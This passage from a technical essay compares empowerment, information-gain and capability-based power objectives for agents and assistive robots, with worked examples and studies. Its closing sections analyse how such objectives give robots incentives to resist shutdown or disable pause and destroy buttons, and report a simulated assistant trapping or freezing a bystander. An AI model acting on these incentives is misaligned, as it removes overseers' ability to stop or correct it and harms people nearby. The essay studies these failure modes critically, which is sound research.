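In the hall example, as before, the agent may wait, pressing a button ends the episode, and the discount is 0.9. The potential is 2*w* inside the hall and zero elsewhere, where *w* is the weight per bit. The agent receives 1.8*w* when it enters, loses 0.2*w* for every step it waits, and loses 2*w* when it presses a button. After discounting, these amounts add up to zero however long it waits. Waiting therefore only delays the real reward, so the agent presses button 1 at once. A bonus of 2*w* for every step in the hall could instead make it wait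 forever.

Because of the same cancellation, the potential can't make a fully trained agent give up more reward for the hall than it would without the potential. A designer who wants the agent to keep its options open permanently needs a bonus that changes the best policy, or a utility function that includes the reason for wanting those options.

That theorem concerns optimal ways of learning. For ordinary reinforcement learning, where an algorithm repeatedly improves a policy, Lidayan and colleagues prove that a potential is safe in the long run if it has an upper limit and never decreases during training. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and after that it can give any policy only a negligible advantage.

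One test used 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. An agent whose potential was the number of different levers tried so far explored more than an agent without a bonus and still settled on the right lever. A bonus for varied recent pulls made the agent keep switching between the right lever and useless ones. In the mountain car task, a bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley led the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using current distance as a potential removed this problem but didn't help the agent learn. Using the greatest distance reached so far in training as the potential helped it reach the goal sooner.

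By the same reasoning, a designer could use the highest empowerment the agent has reached during training as a potential. Garg and colleagues' bonus is similar, but it covers a single episode and the agent receives it directly, so the theorem doesn't apply.

These guarantees apply to the best policy, which a real learner may not find. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) examines a reward for relieving internal needs, which also cancels over an episode and so limits how much an agent can collect. The agent learned to exploit an action that reset its needs directly, although the reward didn't make this the best policy.

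### The agent that walls itself in

Empowerment can make an agent retreat from most of its world. Lidayan and colleagues discuss a 2015 study by Mohamed and Rezende in which empowered agents faced predators or approaching lava. The agents blocked the danger with barricades, even when this left them in a tiny corner. That looks odd if empowerment simply draws agents to open spaces, so Lidayan and colleagues explain it with one of the two expansions of mutual information:

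I(a;s′) = H(a) − H(a|s′)

They treat the first term as a signal of the value of information, because it encourages the agent to try varied actions, including placing barricades. They treat the second as a warning about the value of opportunity. An agent caught by a predator can no longer affect anything, so the next state doesn't reveal which action it took. The agent learns from the penalty to avoid capture before it has lost any task reward.

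The second half of this explanation is more convincing. Having many actions available isn't the same as having something to learn, and the loss of control after capture is enough to explain the wall. A corner with two distinguishable moves gives 1 bit of empowerment at every step, while an open field gives more for a few steps and then nothing once the agent is captured.

Whether the wall is a good idea depends on the goal. If the agent only has to survive, a planner with that goal would build the same wall. If the agent has to reach something on the other side, the planner would compare the risk with the reward, whereas empowerment includes only the risk.

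### Expected free energy as an approximation to optimal planning

Active inference uses a particular information term, and Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, asks how close it brings an agent to optimal planning. Wei compares planners by whether they expect to update their beliefs during the plan and whether their objective rewards gaining information. All of them update their beliefs once they act, including those that don't expect to.

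For the two doors, suppose the agent finds out only later whether it has won, so the sign is its only source of information. If *w* is what one bit is worth in units of utility, the planners value the sign as follows:

| Planner | Expects to use what it learns | Credit for information | Value of the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Naive | No | No | 0 |
| Expected free energy of fixed plans | No | Yes | w |
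| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Yes | 0.5 + w |

The naive planner assigns no value to the sign because it expects to guess afterwards anyway. Expected free energy supplies *w* as the missing value, which is exactly right if *w* is 0.5. Sophisticated inference already includes the correct value and then adds *w*, so Wei concludes that it no longer approximates the optimal planner. Da Costa and colleagues prove a compatible result, that sophisticated inference maximises reward over any finite horizon if its beliefs are exact and its preferences infinitely sharp. In that limit, information has no weight against preferences. Under the same conditions, standard active inference maximises reward only one step ahead.

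Wei's main theorem limits how much expected return each planner can lose relative to the optimal one:

naive planner: loss ≤ A/(1 − γ) + (C + 1)γR_max I/(1 − γ)²

expected free energy: loss ≤ the same amount − (C + 1)I/(1 − γ)

I is the average information gain under the optimal policy, and R_max is the largest reward. A measures how much the optimal policy's actions differ in value from the naive planner's choices, according to the naive planner's estimates. C is an upper bound on how much more often a planner reaches any situation than the optimal planner does.

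The improvement is small. The information term reduces the second part of the naive planner's upper limit on loss by a fraction (1 − γ)/(γR_max). If the largest reward is 1, that is 11% at a discount factor of 0.9 and 1% at 0.99. Reducing the upper limit also doesn't prove that the actual loss is smaller.

The theorem needs strong assumptions too. It assumes that every action yields at least 2 nats of information, which requires at least eight possible observations at each step. The yes-or-no sign supplies only 0.69 nats. It also assumes that the expected free energy planner does no worse than the naive one on the quantity A, which is part of the advantage the theorem is meant to prove. Wei calls these assumptions conservative and notes that in many tasks, uncertainty soon disappears and the three planners behave almost alike. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence for how much the information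 term helps than for how it can help.

Wei also describes how the information term can do harm. For an optimal planner, better-informed beliefs are at least as valuable on average as vague ones. But the information term gives vague beliefs a higher value, because they leave the agent more to learn. If the agent could shuffle the prize between the doors and then read the sign again, each shuffle would let it gain another bit without improving its chance of winning. Wei therefore advises setting preferences strong enough for the total reward to outweigh the total information.

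### Where a separate term helps, does nothing or harms

The two doors can produce all three results with one weight, such as a bonus of 0.4 per bit. The table gives the expected utility without and with this bonus, after the agent has paid for the sign.

| Sign | Planner that ignores future learning | Planner that allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the right door, costs 0.3 | Helps: 0.5 to 0.7 | Does nothing: 0.7 |
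| Shows the right door, costs 0.6 | Does nothing: 0.5 | Harms: 0.5 to 0.4 |
| Settles an unrelated fact, costs 0.3 | Harms: 0.5 to 0.2 | Harms: 0.5 to 0.2 |

Most practical agents are closer to the first column. Nuijten and de Vries's agent without information terms, for example, stayed near its starting position when the goal was beyond its planning horizon. The bonus helps such agents if most of what they can learn is relevant to the task.

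The case for a bonus is less clear when an agent has many rounds to learn. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) proves a limit on the regret of an agent whose weight on information is large enough that, in every round, some action's weighted information gain is at least as large as its expected loss. The regret in each round is then at most the weight times the information gained. The agent can't gain more information than it originally lacked, so total regret is limited too. With a weight of 2 per bit and 3 bits of initial uncertainty, total regret can't exceed 6 on average.

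A constant weight on the information term may be too small. According to *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), an active inference agent with such a weight has some fixed probability of giving up the best action, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. When the reward function is fixed, even a properly calibrated information term gives no better guarantee than counting visits.

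The result changes if someone chooses the goal after seeing what the agent has learned. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* considers a learning method whose estimates are accurate for any single goal fixed in advance. An adversary can choose goals that exploit the remaining errors, and the method's regret then grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes. To avoid this, the agent needs estimates that are accurate for every possible goal at once, so it has a reason to learn things its present goal doesn't require.

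A designer may also want knowledge for its own sake, for instance from a robot that surveys a cave. The first premise then fails unless the utility function includes knowledge. Nuijten and colleagues similarly describe information gain in active inference as an objective in itself. An information term is part of the survey robot's goal, so it doesn't double-count anything, but the designer still has to decide how much one bit of information is worth compared with, say, a damaged wheel.

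## Why more influence does not mean getting more of what is wanted

A robot that assists a person often doesn't know what the person wants, so it can't judge its options by how much they help the person get it. Some researchers have therefore proposed that the robot should increase the person's empowerment, on the assumption that someone with more influence over the world is better able to get whatever they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig) proves that a person must have some influence to reliably get what they want, but can have a great deal of influence and still get nothing they want.

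### Capability, goal revelation and empowerment

In the proof, a person has one of N possible goals, and a robot doesn't know which. The proof compares empowerment with two other quantities.

One is a measure of power from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. A person's capability for a goal, C(g), is the probability that they would reach it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The robot estimates this from a model of how the person behaves, including their mistakes. The person's power then combines their capabilities for all the possible goals:

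power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is above 1, which gives extra weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. They derive the formula from axioms, one of which requires that a choice between two certain outcomes count for more than a choice between two coin tosses. Suppose a person enters the hall and might want any of its four outcomes. Every capability is 1, so their power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In the cell they can reach only one of the four goals, so their power is 0 bits. In the noisy room each capability is 1/4, and with ζ = 2 their power is −2 bits.

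The other quantity is goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal the person is pursuing and the path of states that follows. It measures how much an observer would learn about the goal by watching that path. If all four goals are equally likely beforehand, goal revelation is 2 bits in the hall and zero in the cell and the noisy room. Empowerment here is the closed-loop version, whose formula doesn't include goals.

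### The chain of bounds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

floor set by capability ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence exercised ≤ empowerment

The floor comes from a guessing argument. An observer sees the person get outcome 3 and guesses that they wanted outcome 3. If people usually succeed, this guess is usually right, so the path must carry information about the goal. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns the average chance of failure, *e*, into a minimum number of bits:

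floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

Here h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability *e*. This version sets ζ = 1, has no discounting, and requires that no path satisfy more than one goal. The lower bound is zero if people fail at least as often as they would by guessing at random.

The influence a person exercises is the directed information from their actions to the path under their actual behaviour. A goal can affect the world only through what the person does, so the path can't contain more information about the goal than this directed information. Empowerment is the largest directed information that any way of acting could produce, so the influence exercised can't exceed it.

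Suppose each button in the hall gives its own outcome 90% of the time and otherwise gives one of the other three with equal probability. The lower bound is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16, or 1.37 bits. The other three quantities are also 1.37 bits, so every inequality in the chain is an equality here.

In richer surroundings, people usually have much more influence available than they use. Someone who pursues one of N goals without acting randomly exercises at most log₂ N bits of influence, however much is available, and less if some goals call for the same behaviour. If a hundred goals produce only two observable ways of acting, for example, their path can carry at most 1 bit of information about the goal. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment is still rewarded for all the capacity the person will never use.

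### Seven switches and four locked doors

In the paper's first counterexample, a person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and wants to enter one of them. There is also a board of seven on-off switches that aren't connected to anything. The robot can either enable the switches and lock the doors, or open the doors and freeze the switches. The person then has three steps.

With the switches enabled, the person can flip any one of the seven or wait, which gives eight distinguishable choices at each of the three steps and 8³ = 512 possible paths. With the doors open, they can enter any of the four rooms at any step, or never enter one, which gives 13 paths.

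| The robot enables | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment locks the doors. The difference in empowerment between the switches and the doors grows with more time. Over ten steps, the switches provide 30 bits and the doors provide 5.4.

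The designer could prevent this by counting only the person's location as an outcome, but that choice again builds in some knowledge of what people want.

### Getting the wrong outcome reliably

The paper's other counterexample concerns goal revelation. A person has two possible goals, and a working interface delivers the one they pursue 90% of the time. The rest of the time, it fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An observer can therefore identify the goal from the path 90% of the time, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the wiring is swapped so that a person who pursues either goal gets the other, an observer who knows about the swap can identify the goal just as often. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want, and the floor set by capability falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

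Empowerment doesn't change either, because each action's result is as distinctive as before. A robot therefore can't use either quantity to determine which interface works.

The proof assumes that the person keeps behaving as they did before the swap. In practice, people would soon notice that two buttons were swapped and press the other one. The problem is more serious when results take a long time to appear or people don't get a second try. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that Reddy, Levine and Dragan had found the same problem in assistive interfaces, where shuffling the keys doesn't change the information between a command and its effect. Reddy and colleagues added a term to the objective that works if people give more erratic commands through an unintuitive interface. A swap lowers capability directly, whether or not people's commands become more erratic.

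Swapping is harmless when an agent learns its own skills, as in Ji and colleagues' algorithm. The number assigned to each skill has no meaning before training, so it doesn't matter whether skill 3 or skill 5 ends up kicking the ball to the left. But a person's goals already have a meaning, and an objective designed for learning skills doesn't account for that meaning.

The paper also gives a second floor under goal revelation that a company could estimate from records of how people use its system, even if some goals overlap. If *p* is how often people reach the goal they pursue and *q* is how often the same events would satisfy a randomly chosen goal, goal revelation is at least

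p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With *p* at 90% and *q* at 25%, the formula again gives 1.37 bits. It also gives 0.42 bits when people never reach their goal, because always missing is informative too, so anyone who uses it has to check that people succeed more often than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend it for monitoring only, because a system trained to raise the figure would corrupt the measurement.

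### How often the measures agree

The measures were compared in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, none designed to make the measures differ. In every state, a person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Any outcome could be the goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to produce it.

On average, a state had 0.59 bits of empowerment and 0.50 bits of goal revelation, of which capability guaranteed 0.27 bits. The same state ranked highest of 50 on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. The state with the highest guaranteed goal revelation also had the highest actual goal revelation in 41.8%. The paper compares this agreement to a coin flip, but two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best only 2% of the time. The disagreements were also mostly between good states. On average, the state with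 the highest guarantee had more goal revelation than about 96% of the others.

In these environments, maximising one measure would usually give a good result on the next. But the setup favours agreement between the measures, because it has no useless switches or swapped wiring. Agreement also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew, and real environments have far more of both.

### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

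Heitzig and Potham propose that a robot should maximise people's capability-based power, and they use small mathematical models to compare such a robot with one that maximises empowerment.

One difference is in how many options the robot offers. If every option leads to a different outcome, more options always mean more empowerment. Capability-based power eventually falls, because a person who sometimes chooses badly is less likely to find the right option in a long list. If the strength of the person's tendency to choose well is β, the best number of options is about

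(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

At β = 3 and ζ = 2, the formula gives its highest value when the person has 19 options. The person would then pick the right one only 53% of the time, compared with 87% if there were four options. The value is still higher with 19 because many moderately reachable goals give a higher total than a few reliable ones. In general, at the number of options that maximizes the formula, the person succeeds a little more than (ζ − 1)/ζ of the time, so a designer who wants at least 80% would need a ζ of about 5 instead of the suggested 2.

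A robot that maximises capability may also ask the person to confirm a command. Suppose the person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99 per step. Acting on the first command gives them a capability of 0.89. Asking once for confirmation raises this to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay. A robot that maximises empowerment has no reason to ask, since its objective doesn't account for the person's mistakes. It also has no reason to commit in advance to how it will respond to commands, whereas capability increases when people can predict what the robot will do.

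There is much less evidence from experiments. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, trained a robot in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, which shows that a robot can be useful without knowing what someone wants. The experiment didn't test whether capability works better than empowerment, because opening the door increases both and no robot in it maximised empowerment.

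The capability measure also depends on which goals the designer lists. If the list contains only the four rooms, a robot that maximises capability opens the doors. If every possible state of the world counts as a goal, including every arrangement of the seven switches, the robot would lock the doors again. In three steps, the person could reach 64 arrangements of the switches, including the starting one, for a power of 6 bits. The doors would let them reach four rooms or stay in the hub, for 2.32 bits.

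Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that maximises capability could exploit the choice of goals, and they don't claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself. Their result still gives a reason to start from capability, because high capability guarantees some goal revelation and empowerment, while the reverse is not true. But the guarantee covers only the goals on the list, and it holds for the real person only as far as the robot's model of them is accurate.

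### When helping one person harms another

Most work on empowering people assumes that only one person is present. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a bystander to the usual pair of user and assistant. In its grid worlds, the user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching a goal, and one person's success didn't prevent the other's. The assistant knew neither person's goal. The researchers trained it to increase an estimate of the user's empowerment or one of three simpler measures, such as the number of positions the user could reach.

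All four objectives reduced the bystander's influence in all four example layouts. In one layout, the assistant pushed a box away from the user and into a corridor, which trapped the bystander. The user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had stepped aside. In another, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so increasingly often during training.

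Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the corridor layout by moving the goals. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment. This is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers had designed the layout with a bottleneck and started the user in a trapped position. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a later version of the study found the effect in 27–56% of procedurally generated environments.

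Training the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment largely solved the bystander's problem. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 versions and didn't change significantly in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only them. That loss would be a serious drawback in a wheelchair robot, but perhaps a fair compromise in a shared kitchen.

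A plain sum also allows a large gain for one person to make up for another's complete loss of control. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that limits this:

total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

The sum is over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. If two people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1, the total is 0. If one then falls to 0 bits while the other rises to 10, the total drops slightly below 0, whereas a plain sum would rise from 2 to 10. The protection weakens as more people benefit. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0 while two others each rise from 1 to 3, the total goes up even though the first person has lost their only choice, unless the designer raises ξ. Heitzig and Potham's experiment had only one person, so it didn't test this rule.

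### A robot that values its own options

A robot that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to avoid being switched off, because a robot that is off can't affect anything. A designer who adds an empowerment term to a reward creates this incentive without intending to. A small weight is enough, as with the agent that waits forever in the hall. With the same 2 bits per step and discount of 0.9, any weight above 0.05 per bit makes resisting shutdown worth more to the robot than a single reward of 1 for allowing it. The term also gives the robot a reason to gather resources that increase its options, as Ji and colleagues' agent did in Crafter. The theorems of Turner and colleagues suggest that many ordinary goals create similar incentives, but an empowerment term creates them even when the goal doesn't.

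A robot can also come into conflict with people when nobody tries to switch it off. Shah and colleagues simulated two mechanically linked agents that each maximised their own empowerment. Agents of similar strength cooperated, but when one was stronger, it came to dominate the other.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed to balance the robot's empowerment with the person's. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani replace each law with a quantity the robot can calculate:

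| Asimov's law | Quantity the robot maximises |
|---|---|
| Protect people | The person's empowerment |
| Obey people | Capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors |
| Preserve itself | The robot's own empowerment |

The quantity in the middle row is called transfer empowerment. It gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can influence it and to respond to them predictably.

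Simulations show why the robot's own empowerment isn't enough. When a safety device switched the robot off near a person, its empowerment fell to zero there and was highest further away. In a computer game, a companion driven by empowerment always avoided the player's line of fire, because its model treated every action by the player as equally likely, including shooting it. The person's empowerment and transfer empowerment counteract this tendency to keep away. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in front of a laser that was blocking the person's path. Transfer empowerment was high in a ring around the person, where their movements determined whether the safety device switched the robot off.

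Salge and Polani themselves raise objections to their proposal. The robot would need to recognise people and know what they can sense and do. It would also plan over a short period, so it might oppose a restriction that benefits someone in the long run. Salge and Polani don't claim to offer a complete account of ethical behaviour.

The other objections follow from the results on goals. The person's empowerment can increase through control of switches they don't care about. High transfer empowerment doesn't mean that the robot obeys, because a robot that reliably turns left when told to turn right scores as highly as one that turns right. Asimov's laws also have a strict order, while the game companion used a weighted sum, so the designer has to decide how much of the robot's empowerment is worth one bit of the person's.

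The game's designers made the companion less inclined to flee by having it assume that the player would never do anything that removed all of the companion's empowerment. This "trust" assumption suits a game, but it makes a robot ignore the possibility of shutdown rather than accept being shut down, and it is false exactly when a person has decided to switch the robot off.

Leaving out the robot's own empowerment doesn't remove the problem either. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot whose only objective is a person's power, and which can enable or disable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. It usually enables the pause button and disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It may also disable the pause button if it expects the person to use it often or estimates that its own help is very valuable. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear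 that this is undesirable, since the robot does it only when it increases people's power as the paper measures it. But if the robot overestimates how helpful it is, it will disable a button that the person has good reason to press.
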